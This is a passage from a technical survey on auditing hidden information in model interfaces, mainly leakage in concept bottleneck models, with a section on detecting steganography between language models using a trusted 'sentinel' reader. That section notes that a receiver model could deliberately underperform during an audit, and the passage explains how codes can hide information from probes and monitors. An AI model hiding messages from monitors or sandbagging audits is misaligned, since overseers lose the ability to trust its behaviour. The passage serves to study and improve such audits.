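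The same theorem also shows that, for each distribution that defeats a given test, another valid test detects it from a moderate number of samples. Someone who knows what pattern to look for can find it easily, just as someone with the table could demonstrate the 20-bit leak from a handful of samples, but an auditor who doesn't know the pattern has too many to check.

Zhang (2016), in *BET on Independence*, considers points placed at random on the two diagonals of a square, which form an X. The horizontal and vertical positions are each uniform, but they depend strongly on each other, since knowing one leaves only two possible values for the other. Zhang then divides the square into 4 smaller squares with an X in each, then into 16, then into 64. The points always lie on lines, so the mutual information is infinite at every stage, yet they cover the square more and more evenly. With 64 crosses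 and 20,000 points, many standard tests failed to detect the dependence, although a person could see the pattern in a plot. Zhang proved that for any test and any number of samples, some strongly dependent distribution goes almost undetected.

These results concern tests that fail to find dependence. When a test does find dependence, an auditor can trust the finding, because shuffling the pairs shows how large the test's score gets by chance, whatever the distribution.

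Measuring what the interface reveals beyond the true concepts is even harder. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes an exercise on testing whether two variables are independent once a third is known. If the third variable is discrete, a valid test can report dependence with probability at most its false alarm rate plus the chance that some value of the third variable repeats. The table argument has the same form, since a secret is independent of itself given the interface only when the interface determines the secret. For concept bottlenecks, the bound means that if few birds share exactly the same 112 attributes, an auditor who makes no assumptions can't even show that leakage is present.

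When the third variable is continuous, *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) proves that no valid test has any power. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) extends the hardness results to smooth densities, but notes that tests with a weaker, long-run guarantee can be powerful against many forms of dependence.

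#### How many samples would be enough

When both variables have a limited number of values, enough samples do settle the question. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, worked out how many samples a test needs to distinguish zero mutual information from at least ε, in the worst case. If the variables have a and c possible values, with a the larger, the number is

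min { a^(3/4) c^(1/4) / ε, a^(2/3) c^(1/3) / ε^(4/3) },

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. A pass is then evidence that the mutual information is below ε, and repeating the test on fresh data makes that evidence as strong as the auditor wants.

For a yes-or-no fact, an 8-bit score and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 7,600 samples. With a 32-bit score, it gives 1.5 billion. For the 20-bit secret and the three 16-bit numbers, ruling out a leak of ε = 1 takes about 4 × 10^11 samples. This is far more than the 20 million at which repeats become likely, because the test must also detect partial leaks and work when interface values are not equally common.

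The easiest remedy is to give the interface fewer values by rounding the score. The model itself has to pass on the rounded score, so rounding only for the analysis isn't enough.

Assuming smoothness also helps. Berrett and colleagues showed that their test has guaranteed power if the dependence doesn't vary too sharply from point to point. A developer worried about accidental leakage might reasonably accept this assumption, since an accidental leak is unlikely to follow a random table. It is much harder to defend if someone may have trained the network to hide information.

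### Upper bounds that need no assumptions

The interface's capacity gives an exact upper bound, because an interface with M possible states can carry at most log₂ M bits about anything. Three 16-bit numbers can carry 48 bits, so this bound can't rule out that they reveal all of a 20-bit secret. For the bound to guarantee that at most 5 bits of the secret get through, the interface could have at most 32 states.

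A tighter bound accounts for how often each state occurs. The mutual information between the interface and any secret is at most the interface's entropy, which is at most the average loss of any model that predicts the interface. McAllester and Stratos note that their limit on certified lower bounds does not apply to such upper bounds.

Take a hard bottleneck with 112 yes-or-no attributes. Many of the attributes go together, so a good model can describe a bird's list in far fewer than 112 bits. Suppose the auditor trains such a model, averages its probabilities equally with uniform ones so that no loss exceeds 113 bits, and measures a mean loss of 30 bits on 10,000 fresh photographs. The margin at 95% confidence is

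113 × √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 1.5 bits.

The interface therefore carries at most 31.5 bits about anything, including secrets nobody has thought of. In the table example, the method fails because all 2^48 values are equally likely, so no model can describe them in fewer than 48 bits on average.

Both bounds cover all the information that crosses the interface, including the intended part. An interface that identifies one of 200 species must carry about 7.6 bits, and a bound that large can't rule out a one-bit secret. The auditor can subtract the intended part by predicting the interface from the true concepts. For a deterministic model with a hard bottleneck, the information the interface carries about the input beyond the true concepts equals the entropy of the predicted concepts given the true ones. If each of the 112 predictions is right 99.9% of the time, that entropy is at most 112 × 0.0114,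 or about 1.3 bits. At 95% accuracy, the limit rises to 32 bits.

So a hard bottleneck with extremely accurate concepts can be shown to pass little information beyond those concepts. The method is much less useful for soft scores, because the final decimals of a score are hard to predict even from the true concepts, and every unpredictable digit adds to the bound, whether or not it means anything.

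For small tables, the auditor can bound the information about a named fact directly. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* gives an example with two yes-or-no variables whose true mutual information is 0.105 bits. From 100,000 samples, the paper's basic formula puts the upper limit at 0.256 bits with 95% confidence, and a version that uses the observed frequencies puts it at 0.157. The basic formula's bound loosens quickly for larger tables. With a 256-level score and a yes-or-no fact, its margin is 0.53 bits from a million samples and still 0.07 bits from 100 million.

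Adding noise of known size also limits how much information can cross. If a number has variance at most P before the model adds noise, and the model always adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², the noisy number carries at most ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits. When P is three times σ², this limit is 1 bit.

### Bounds that need the conditional distribution

Some estimators have a formula that is an upper bound on mutual information. The best known is CLUB, short for contrastive log-ratio upper bound. With P for true pairs and Q for shuffled pairs, it is

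I(X;Y) ≤ E_P[log p(y|x)] − E_Q[log p(y|x)].

The mutual information is the first term minus the average of log p(y). Replacing log p(y) with the shuffled term can only increase the result, because p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over all x, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

The bound can be loose. For one pair with correlation 0.9 in the Gaussian example, it gives 4.26 nats, while the true value is 0.83. At a correlation of 0.1, it gives about twice the true value, which would still be useful to an auditor trying to show that a leak is small.

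The more serious problem is that the formula contains p(y|x), the true distribution of the secret given the interface. An auditor who knew that distribution would already know how much leaks. In practice, people substitute a trained model q(y|x), and the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

The table example shows how wrong it can be. A model trained on a million samples has learned nothing about interface values it hasn't seen, so its best prediction for a new one is that all 20-bit secrets are equally likely. The two terms are then equal and the estimate is zero, although 20 bits cross. (With the true distribution, the formula would give infinity, because the shuffled pairs include combinations that never occur.)

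### What access to the weights adds

An auditor who has the network's weights can do more than draw samples from it. If there are only a few thousand possible inputs, the auditor can run them all and compute the mutual information exactly. For a larger network, the auditor can search for two inputs that produce the same interface value but have different secrets. Such a pair proves that the interface value doesn't always determine the secret, but doesn't show how often it does.

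The weights also make it less plausible that the network contains the random table. A table of 2^48 entries with 20 bits each takes up about 700 terabytes, far more than the weights of any ordinary network could store. But a function can look random without a large table. A cipher, for example, is a short program whose output is designed to look random to anyone without the key. If a network contained a cipher, the key would be somewhere in the weights. The auditor would have to reverse engineer the network to recognise the key, and more samples wouldn't solve that problem.

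For many secrets, the network doesn't contain the table. For example, whether a cancer has spread is a fact about the patient. The weights determine how a biopsy image becomes a tumour-grade score, but not which images come from patients with metastases. The auditor can learn that only from patient records, and the argument about repeats applies to those records even if the auditor understands the network completely.

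An auditor can avoid this difficulty by inserting a random number into each input, as is done for certified lower bounds. Only the network's behaviour is then unknown, but an upper bound still has to cover every way the network might encode the number.

### What a failed probe shows

When auditors can't bound the total information crossing the interface, they usually use probes instead. If the probes fail, this shows at most that no probe of the kind they tried can recover the information, and a different kind may still succeed.

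*Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (Wu, 2026) proves that even a slightly stronger family can extract far more. The theorem is about a memory of one-bit cells and a reader that may look at only r of them. The reader can choose each cell after seeing the previous ones and can do unlimited computation on what it finds.

One way to store a secret bit uses r + 1 cells. The first r cells hold the results of r coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1. The last cell holds the parity of the secret and all the tosses, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. For example, with r = 2, a secret of 1 and tosses of 0 and 1, the last cell holds 0. Any two of the three cells look like independent coin tosses, whatever the secret is, but the parity of all three equals the secret.

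Repeating this for N secret bits takes N(r + 1) cells, which together hold all N bits of information. A reader limited to r look-ups learns nothing about any of the bits. With one more look-up, it can recover any single bit it chooses. An invertible recoding of the cells puts each secret bit in its own cell, where the reader can find it with one look-up.

Wu also equates the most that a permitted sequence of look-ups can reveal about a secret with the usable information for readers who follow those sequences and may then report any probabilities. In the theorem, this quantity jumps from nothing to everything when the budget increases by one.

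The cells are not neurons, and Wu warns against counting a whole pass through a network as one look-up. A neural probe receives all the activations at once, so the theorem doesn't limit it directly. The hard part would be learning what to combine. If 20 secret bits were spread over 200 cells in groups of ten, there would be about 2 × 10^16 ways to choose ten cells, and any group that missed one of the right cells would look like pure noise.

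A second theorem gives a condition under which simple readers recover most of the information. Suppose the memory has exactly N cells for N independent, evenly balanced bits. If changing one bit of the content changes an average of 1.01 cells, then single look-ups recover at least 80% of the information. Hiding information from such readers therefore requires spare cells or a code in which a small change to the content changes many cells. A trained network often has a lot of spare capacity, so an auditor can't assume that the condition holds.

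### Comparing the receiver with a trusted reader

When hidden information is meant for a particular receiver, such as the next module of a network or another copy of the same language model, the auditor can watch what the receiver does with it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the receiver with a trusted reader, called the sentinel. The sentinel should be about as capable as the receiver but should not know any private code.

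They begin by extending usable information from prediction to decisions. The auditor chooses a task with a correct answer Y, some background X that everyone can see, and a utility u that scores each response. The utility could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a family V of readers, the gain from the interface content Z is

gain_V = max E[u(Y, d(X, Z))] − max E[u(Y, d(X))],

where each maximum is over the readers d in the family. If the responses are probabilities and the utility is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, this is ordinary usable information. Anwar and colleagues prefer accuracy for language models, because comparing probabilities across different models is unreliable.

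The gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's gain. Dividing it by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap with a maximum of 1. Suppose the concept scores raise the accuracy of the biopsy model's final module in choosing treatments from 50% to 90%, and raise a clinician's accuracy from 50% to 60%. The module gains 40 points and the clinician gains 10, so the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.75. Three quarters of the module's benefit therefore depends on something the clinician can't read in the scores.

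Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on language models, controlling how much the sentinel could understand. The normalised gap was close to zero when the receiver and the sentinel were the same model, and it grew as the sentinel understood less. In one test, a receiver gained 52 points of accuracy and a partly informed sentinel gained 37, a normalised gap of 0.29. The gap rose to 0.92 when the sentinel had no relevant knowledge. In another experiment, which used six ways of passing on a hidden attribute, the receiver was always right and the gap ranged from 27 to 52 points.

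These tests show that the measure responds correctly when the experimenters know what is hidden and have chosen a task that depends on it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model does not know what is hidden and so cannot deliberately choose such a task.

#### The choice of sentinel

A weak sentinel can produce a gap even when the message contains no hidden code. In an example from the paper, the message is the right answer, 0 or 1, with random noise added. A receiver that compares the message with a threshold is right 69% of the time. A sentinel that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, so the gap is 19 points.

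Even a capable sentinel may perform below its ability. In one of the six cases, the sentinel's accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it first rewrote the text in its own style, so much of the original gap came from poor measurement. In a separate test, giving sentinels more time to reason also reduced the gap. A newer model isn't always a better sentinel. When the receiver was a version of GPT-4.1, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 left smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, perhaps because they shared some of the receiver's tendencies. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels and taking a gap more seriously if it persists with the strong ones.

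The receiver can also cause errors. If it deliberately performs badly during the audit, its gain falls and the gap shrinks.

#### The choice of task

The gap for one task is weak evidence about the gap for another. Anwar and colleagues measured the gap for two tasks on the same texts. It stayed near zero for giving the answer to a problem but rose sharply for detecting a particular kind of remark.

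They also proved that testing more tasks can't remove this weakness. For any finite list of tasks, some message has a gap of zero on every listed task and a positive gap on a task outside the list. A related theorem describes information that becomes useful only when combined with another fact. If the receiver lacks that fact during the audit but knows it during use, the gap can be zero in the audit and positive afterwards. Adding tasks still helps, because each one rules out some of the information that could otherwise stay hidden.

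A small gap also doesn't mean that little information crosses. In a test with loan applications, the receiver and the sentinel both reached about 88% accuracy after reading a summary. The sentinel had started lower, so it gained more, and the normalised gap was −1 even though the summary was plainly informative. The gap measures what the receiver can read and the sentinel can't, so an auditor who wants a narrow interface has to look at the receiver's own gain.

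That gain is easiest to limit when the receiver is a fixed module with few possible outputs. If the biopsy model recommends one of two treatments, the recommendations and the patients' metastasis status form a table with four cells. Confidence intervals for small tables then give a valid upper bound on how much the recommendation reveals about metastasis, with no assumptions about the module or the scores. The bound applies only to the current module, because a retrained version may use information in the scores that the current one does not.

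## Do leakage scores track how concept bottleneck models behave?

Concept bottleneck models are good for testing audits because researchers can compare a measurement of the interface with the model's behavior. They estimate how much extra information the concept scores carry, then replace the scores with the true concept values and see whether the model's answers improve. If a leakage score is useful, models with more leakage should gain less accuracy from these interventions, or even lose some.

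### How concept scores come to leak

Leakage starts with how people train these models. In joint training, the concept predictor g and the final module f learn together by minimizing

λ × concept loss + label loss,

where λ sets how much the concepts count. The label loss falls whenever the scores give f something useful, whether or not it has anything to do with the named concepts. Soft scores leave room for this. Both 0.6 and 0.9 count as "present", so the network can use the difference between them to pass on something else without making its concept predictions less accurate. The concept loss does penalize a 0.6 for a concept that is present, but the penalty matters little when λ is small.

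Parisini and colleagues show the effect in a toy problem with two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is 1 if either concept is present. With λ = 1, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and the label, although concept accuracy was about the same as in a hard model. With λ = 0.01, the scores' distribution looked more like the label's than the concept's.

Independent training removes the incentive for leakage because g learns only to predict the concepts, and f learns only to predict the label from true concept values.

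In 2021, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a prediction, and found that accurate concept predictors may also rely on features that don't define the concept. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed the same year that soft scores let the final module use information about other concepts or the label. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei's group also found leakage through hard scores, though it was weaker.

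A hard score is always 0 or 1, but it can still leak information through its errors. If a model wrongly reports a high tumour grade more often for patients with metastases, its errors carry information about metastasis. Parisini and colleagues count independently trained hard models as free of leakage by construction. This reasonably describes what f has learned to exploit, but the scores themselves may still contain extra information.

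### Two scores, a concept or a pair at a time

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with two scores. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) compares how much the predicted concept ĉ_i and the true concept c_i each reveal about the label y:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

Suppose two treatments are equally common, so H(y) is 1 bit. If the true tumour grade provides 0.28 bits of information about the right treatment and the predicted grade provides 0.53, the score for that concept is 0.25. The model's overall CTL is the average of its concepts' scores.

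Interconcept leakage (ICL) asks whether two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true ones do:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j))).

The overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts. Parisini and colleagues estimate the quantities in both formulas with KSG, the nearest-neighbour method. Each estimate involves only one concept and the label, or two concepts, so the dimension stays low enough for such methods to work well.

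Espinosa Zarlenga defines the same two kinds of leakage by inequalities. Task leakage occurs when a concept's representation carries more information about the task label than the concept's true value does, I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y). Interconcept leakage occurs when the representation carries more information about a different concept than the true value does, I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j). The subscripts must differ because I(Ĉ_i; C_i) cannot exceed I(C_i; C_i), which is the concept's whole entropy.

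If the estimates were exact, a positive CTL would prove that the predicted concept contains information about the label that its true value lacks. But a CTL of zero wouldn't prove that the predicted concept contains no such information, because the formula measures a net change. A predicted grade could lose some of the true grade's information about the label through misreadings and gain the same amount from signs of metastasis, and its CTL would be zero.

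ICL's maximum of 1 holds for discrete variables, but the entropy of a continuous score depends on the score's scale and can't be positive if the score lies between 0 and 1. The ICL value therefore depends on how the investigator estimates entropy, and recoding probabilities as raw scores can change it. CTL avoids this problem because it divides by the entropy of a label with a fixed list of values.

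The scores are also hard to apply to concept embedding models, in which f reads a vector for each concept. KSG's bias depends on the number of dimensions, so the difference between an estimate for a 16-dimensional vector and one for a yes-or-no concept includes bias as well as leakage. Parisini and colleagues instead compare the vectors' mutual information across models, without subtracting an estimate for the true concepts.

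### How the scores compare with interventions

Parisini and colleagues tested the scores against a measure of behaviour called the intervention score. To calculate it, they trained a separate final module on the true concepts and measured its accuracy, then subtracted the accuracy of the model's own final module, f, when it was given all the true concepts. The difference is the accuracy lost because f was fitted to inputs other than the true values.

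Ordinary accuracy can be near-perfect despite this loss. On 3dshapes, a dataset of computer-generated images, two soft models both had concept and label accuracies that rounded to 100%. One had an intervention score of zero. The other, trained with a smaller λ, had a score of 0.674, so its accuracy under intervention was 67 percentage points below what the true concepts allow. CTL and ICL ranked the models correctly in this pair and in two similar pairs.

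For hard models, both scores stayed close to zero whether or not the true concepts were strongly correlated. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), trains small networks to predict each true concept from another concept's representation. Unlike the other two scores, it gave hard models values similar to those of models with substantial leakage.

Parisini and colleagues then trained both soft models and models that pass on raw scores, using various values of λ. This table gives the correlation between each leakage score and the intervention score.

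| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes, weakly correlated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strongly correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| dSprites (simple shapes), weakly correlated | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly correlated | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| TabularToy (synthetic table), weakly correlated | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly correlated | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
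| CUB (birds) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL's correlation was statistically significant on all eight, and ICL's on five. But a correlation of 0.84 accounts for about 71% of the variation in the intervention score, and one of 0.49 for only 24%. The weakest result comes from HAM10K, the only medical dataset in the table.

The choice of models also makes the correlations easier to obtain. Lowering λ increases leakage and makes f less able to use true concepts, so any quantity that tracks λ would correlate with the intervention score to some extent. The results are good evidence that CTL can rank versions of one design trained with different settings, but weaker evidence that it can compare different designs.

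Parisini and colleagues also used the leakage scores to study what causes leakage. Raising λ reduced leakage, but not to zero, and when λ was above about 10 the models often learned the label badly. Raw concept scores leaked more than probabilities. Removing concepts that the label depends on increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a final module too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9, because the concept scores then had to include part of the calculation that f couldn't do.

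### Measuring all the concepts together

Makonnen and colleagues measure how much the full set of predicted concepts reveals about the label to someone who already knows all the true concepts:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

The leakage estimate compares two classifiers, one trained to predict the label from the true concepts and the other from the true and predicted concepts together. The estimate is the first classifier's average loss on fresh data minus the second's. If those losses are 0.9 and 0.6 bits, the estimated leakage is 0.3 bits.

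The estimate, like the difference of entropies that McAllester and Stratos proposed, is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It becomes a lower bound, apart from sampling error, only if the first classifier is as good as possible. An auditor might build such a classifier for a few yes-or-no concepts by counting labels for each combination of concept values, but not for the 50 or 200 concepts in the experiments.

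Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on synthetic data in which they controlled the leakage.

1. They drew 500 or 2,500 random features for each case.
2. They used the first b features to generate the true concepts.
3. They built the predicted concepts from those features and a leakage term based on the remaining ones.
4. They chose one of five labels at random, with probabilities that a random neural network computed from the true concepts and the leakage term.

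As b grows, fewer features remain for the leakage term, so the estimate should fall. It fell in nearly all the settings, but the result depended heavily on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the clearest trend. A small neural network did reasonably well when there was little noise. Estimates from random forests, which average many trees, often barely changed when the leakage did.

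Some estimates were negative, which happens when the second classifier predicts worse than the first despite having more inputs, for example because it has overfitted. The smallest datasets had 500 cases, with only 75 for testing.

The design also has no known true leakage value to compare with the estimates. Makonnen and colleagues knew only which settings should leak more, so a classifier that always found a tenth of the leakage could have passed. They also trained real soft models on synthetic data, and the estimate fell as λ rose, as expected.

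### Leaks that the measures miss

Suppose a model uses two concepts, high tumour grade and inflammation, to predict whether a patient's cancer has spread. Grade is high in half the patients, inflammation is present in half, and the cancer has spread in half, each independently of the other two. The network encodes a binary digit in the decimals of each concept's score.

| | Hidden digit 0 | Hidden digit 1 |
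|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Concept present | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The first hidden digit depends on some irrelevant feature of the image and is 0 or 1 equally often. The second matches the first if the cancer has not spread and differs if it has. The label is therefore the exclusive-or of the two digits, which is 1 when they differ.

Neither score alone gives any information about the label, because each hidden digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the cancer has spread, so both CTL values are zero. The two digits are also independent of each other across all patients, so ICL is zero too. But the two scores together determine the label, so they leak one bit.

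The intervention score also misses this leak. The true concepts contain no information about metastasis, so a module trained on them is right half the time. The leaking model is also right half the time once it receives the true concepts, so the difference between the two is zero. To find the leak, an auditor would have to compare the leaking model's accuracy before the intervention (100%) with its accuracy afterward (50%).

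The joint measure of Makonnen and colleagues can detect the leak. The true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, and adding the predicted concepts removes it, so the measure's exact value is 1 bit. But the second classifier has to learn the combination, which a linear classifier can't do. Tree-based methods may struggle when there are many concepts, because they choose one split at a time and no single split helps here.

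Parisini and colleagues consider such higher-order effects generally less important, which is plausible for many models. A linear final module couldn't use this code, so creating it would not reduce the training loss.

Even a linear module can use a leak spread thinly over many concepts. Suppose that each of 112 scores encodes a separate guess about metastasis that is right 56% of the time, and that the guesses' errors are independent. Each score carries about 0.01 bits, so the average CTL is 0.01, which estimation error could easily hide. But a majority vote of the guesses is right about 90% of the time, so together the scores carry at least half a bit.

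The joint measure has a different limitation: when the true concepts determine the label, H(y | c) is zero, so the measure is zero whatever the predicted concepts contain. On 3dshapes, a final module trained on the true concepts predicted the label perfectly, so the joint measure would be zero for the model that fell 67 points short under intervention. The true concepts also determine the label in the standard version of CUB, because each species has its own attribute profile. In these cases leakage adds no new information about the label, but it puts information in the wrong concept scores, and f learns to use it there. CTL and ICL can detect this misplaced information.

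Neither approach is designed to find hidden facts unrelated to the label. Almudévar and colleagues trained models to recognize an object's shape in computer-generated images and tested whether the concept representations revealed a factor unrelated to shape. On two datasets, the representations in ordinary concept bottleneck models removed 7% and 21% of the uncertainty about that factor, beyond what the true concepts revealed. An auditor concerned about privacy would have to name such facts and test for each one.

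### When the label prediction bypasses the concepts

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark in which models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. The researchers chose the rule that maps body parts to types, so they know which concepts matter. In one version, the robots in the training set have only six of the ten kinds of foot, and the concept list leaves out the other four.

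They computed CTL and ICL for four designs, using one training run of each. They also intervened by supplying either the true concept values or the model's own predictions, rounded to "present" or "absent". Rounding leaves every predicted concept the same but removes any other information in the representation. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots they chose for intervention.

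| Model | CTL | ICL | Own answers, rounded | True values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Probabilistic model | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

Among the first three models, those with a higher CTL benefit less from true concept values. The energy-based model is an exception. Its CTL is almost zero because, before any intervention, it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. After an intervention, it switches to predicting from the concepts. On a version with automatically labelled concepts, correcting at most one concept per robot reduced its accuracy from 83.8% to 66.2%.

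The formulas are not at fault here, because the concept scores of this model are not the interface that its answers normally depend on.

By contrast, the standard model had a CTL of 0.052, but rounding its concept scores had no effect on accuracy, so f apparently did not rely on any extra information in them.

Rounding is a useful test on its own, and it needs only the labels, not the true concept values. It would also expose the exclusive-or leak, because rounding erases the hidden digits and accuracy falls to 50%. As with any test of behaviour, the result applies only to the current final module.

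Skirzyński and colleagues used rounding to explain why interventions hurt models with automatically generated concepts. When a language model had written the concepts, replacing the standard design's predicted concept values with the true ones lowered its accuracy by 7.8 points, and rounding its predictions lowered accuracy by the same amount. The interventions did harm by removing the extra information in the unrounded predictions, not by supplying wrong values.

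The problem also appears with real photographs. On 25 bird species from CUB, a model with automatically labelled concepts was 84.8% accurate, but only 44.5% after Skirzyński and colleagues corrected every concept. With human annotations, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. (Each figure comes from a single training run.)

### Training a model to lower its own score

If CTL measures something undesirable, developers could train models to reduce it. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, add this penalty to the training loss:

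[ (Î(ĉ_i; y) − Î(c_i; y)) / H(y) ]².

Nearest-neighbour counts don't provide a usable gradient, so mutual information is estimated from smooth curves fitted to the scores of each class. Squaring the difference also penalizes a score that carries less information about the label than the true concept does.

On a dataset of news articles and images, the penalty reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. CTL also fell by 30%, with almost no change in accuracy, when the linear final layer was replaced with one that learns a curve for each concept and adds the results. This supports the finding that an overly simple final module causes leakage.

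A low CTL is weaker evidence after this kind of training, because the network may have learned to encode information in ways that CTL doesn't detect. The exclusive-or code would satisfy the penalty perfectly. A very fine pattern in the scores might too, since the fitted curves blur small differences. With 1,000 samples, the blur is about a quarter of the scores' standard deviation.

Two results suggest that the reduction was real. ICL fell too, although the penalty doesn't include it, and the model was the only one of four designs whose accuracy consistently improved as Moreau and colleagues corrected more concepts. The model's final layer also can't use an exclusive-or code, because it only adds up separate contributions from each concept. A more flexible final module would need a separate check for leaks through combinations of scores.

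A language model proposed the 195 "true" concepts in this experiment, and two other models assigned their values by measuring how similar each article and image was to the concept's name. If those values already contain hints about the article's category, the penalty does not count the hints as leakage. A low score then shows that the model matches its automatic annotations, which may not match what a person means by the concept.

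### Is leakage always a fault?

Almudévar and colleagues argue that ordinary training imposes no real bottleneck. They add a penalty that makes each component predictable from its concept alone, and they also add noise to the components.

Their results show that accuracy can depend heavily on leakage. On one set of images, ordinary concept bottleneck models identified the object's shape with 99.9% accuracy, and their representations removed 28% of the uncertainty about a relevant factor missing from the concept list. With the strongest penalty, their classifiers could no longer recover the factor, and accuracy fell to 24.9%. On CUB, accuracy fell less, from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues regard the loss as evidence that the model has stopped relying on information outside its concepts, not as a defect.

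Espinosa Zarlenga draws the opposite conclusion and wants developers to control leakage, not eliminate it. He argues that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. In the biopsy example, a model that sees only local concepts can't take metastasis into account, however well it predicts those concepts.

He calls leakage benign when each concept's representation divides into two parts. An intervention changes one part, C̄_i, and leaves the residual R_i alone. The residuals together, R, should supply everything about the label that the concept list misses:

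I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The first part should contribute what the concept itself contributes, given everything else:

I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i),

where the subscript −i means all the other concepts.

To encourage this, he also trains the model to minimize its label loss when it is given all the true concepts. If interventions leave the residuals intact and f is flexible enough, the minimum of this loss is H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C), so minimizing it maximizes the information the residuals add about the label beyond the concepts. The second condition has no comparable guarantee. He suggests that networks tend to satisfy it because reusing the part that an intervention changes is simpler than encoding the concept again elsewhere.

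His main experiment uses CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. One model adds 500 unlabelled neurons alongside the concept scores, which gives it ample capacity to leak information. The comparison model has almost no leakage because its final module was trained on the true concepts.

| | With 500 extra neurons and the added loss | Independent training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 73.3% | 47.6% |
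| Concept prediction (AUROC) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The model with extra neurons also improved when he corrected its concepts, which the same design failed to do without the added loss. For each species, he compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two independently trained models with different random seeds (4.45). Without the added loss, they shared 2.01.

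These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful interventions. But the added loss trains the model on the situation used in the intervention test, so good results on that test are unsurprising, just as a low CTL would be after training the model to reduce CTL. Examining only the five largest weights also misses the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. The extra neurons must matter a great deal, since accuracy is 26 points higher with them.

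The benefit may also depend on whether the cases resemble the training data. In the robot benchmark, the vectors of concept embedding models contained the missing foot shape. Probes trained on the unfamiliar robots recovered it with at least 99% accuracy, but probes trained on familiar robots scored between 30% and 90% on the unfamiliar ones. The models' own final modules made little use of the information, apparently because they had learned to use it only in the form it took during training.

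Parisini and colleagues had already objected in 2025 to treating interventions as the decisive test. In their view, poor results under intervention show that a model leaks, but good results don't rule out leakage. This also limits their own validation, because a correlation between CTL and the intervention score can't show that CTL finds the leakage that interventions miss.

Concept embedding models show how leakage can make interventions look effective. In these models, an intervention selects whichever of a concept's two vectors, "present" or "absent", matches the truth. Developers usually intervene during training too, so the network can learn to put more information about the label in the vector likely to be selected. Correcting a concept then improves the answer partly because the selected vector gives f more information about the label. Parisini and colleagues found this pattern on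 TabularToy and CUB, but not on the other three datasets.

Espinosa Zarlenga responds to worries about readability by arguing that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no model can fully explain its predictions from an incomplete concept list. The second claim seems too strong. An incomplete list can't explain the true label, but it can fully explain an independently trained hard model's predictions, even the wrong ones, because they depend only on the listed concepts.

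The better model depends on what the clinician needs. If signs of metastasis pass through a separate channel, correcting the tumour grade changes only the grade, and the recommendation can still take the metastasis into account. That is enough for a clinician who wants accurate advice that they can correct. But a clinician who needs to know why the model recommended a treatment can't see the metastasis signal, or correct it when it is wrong.
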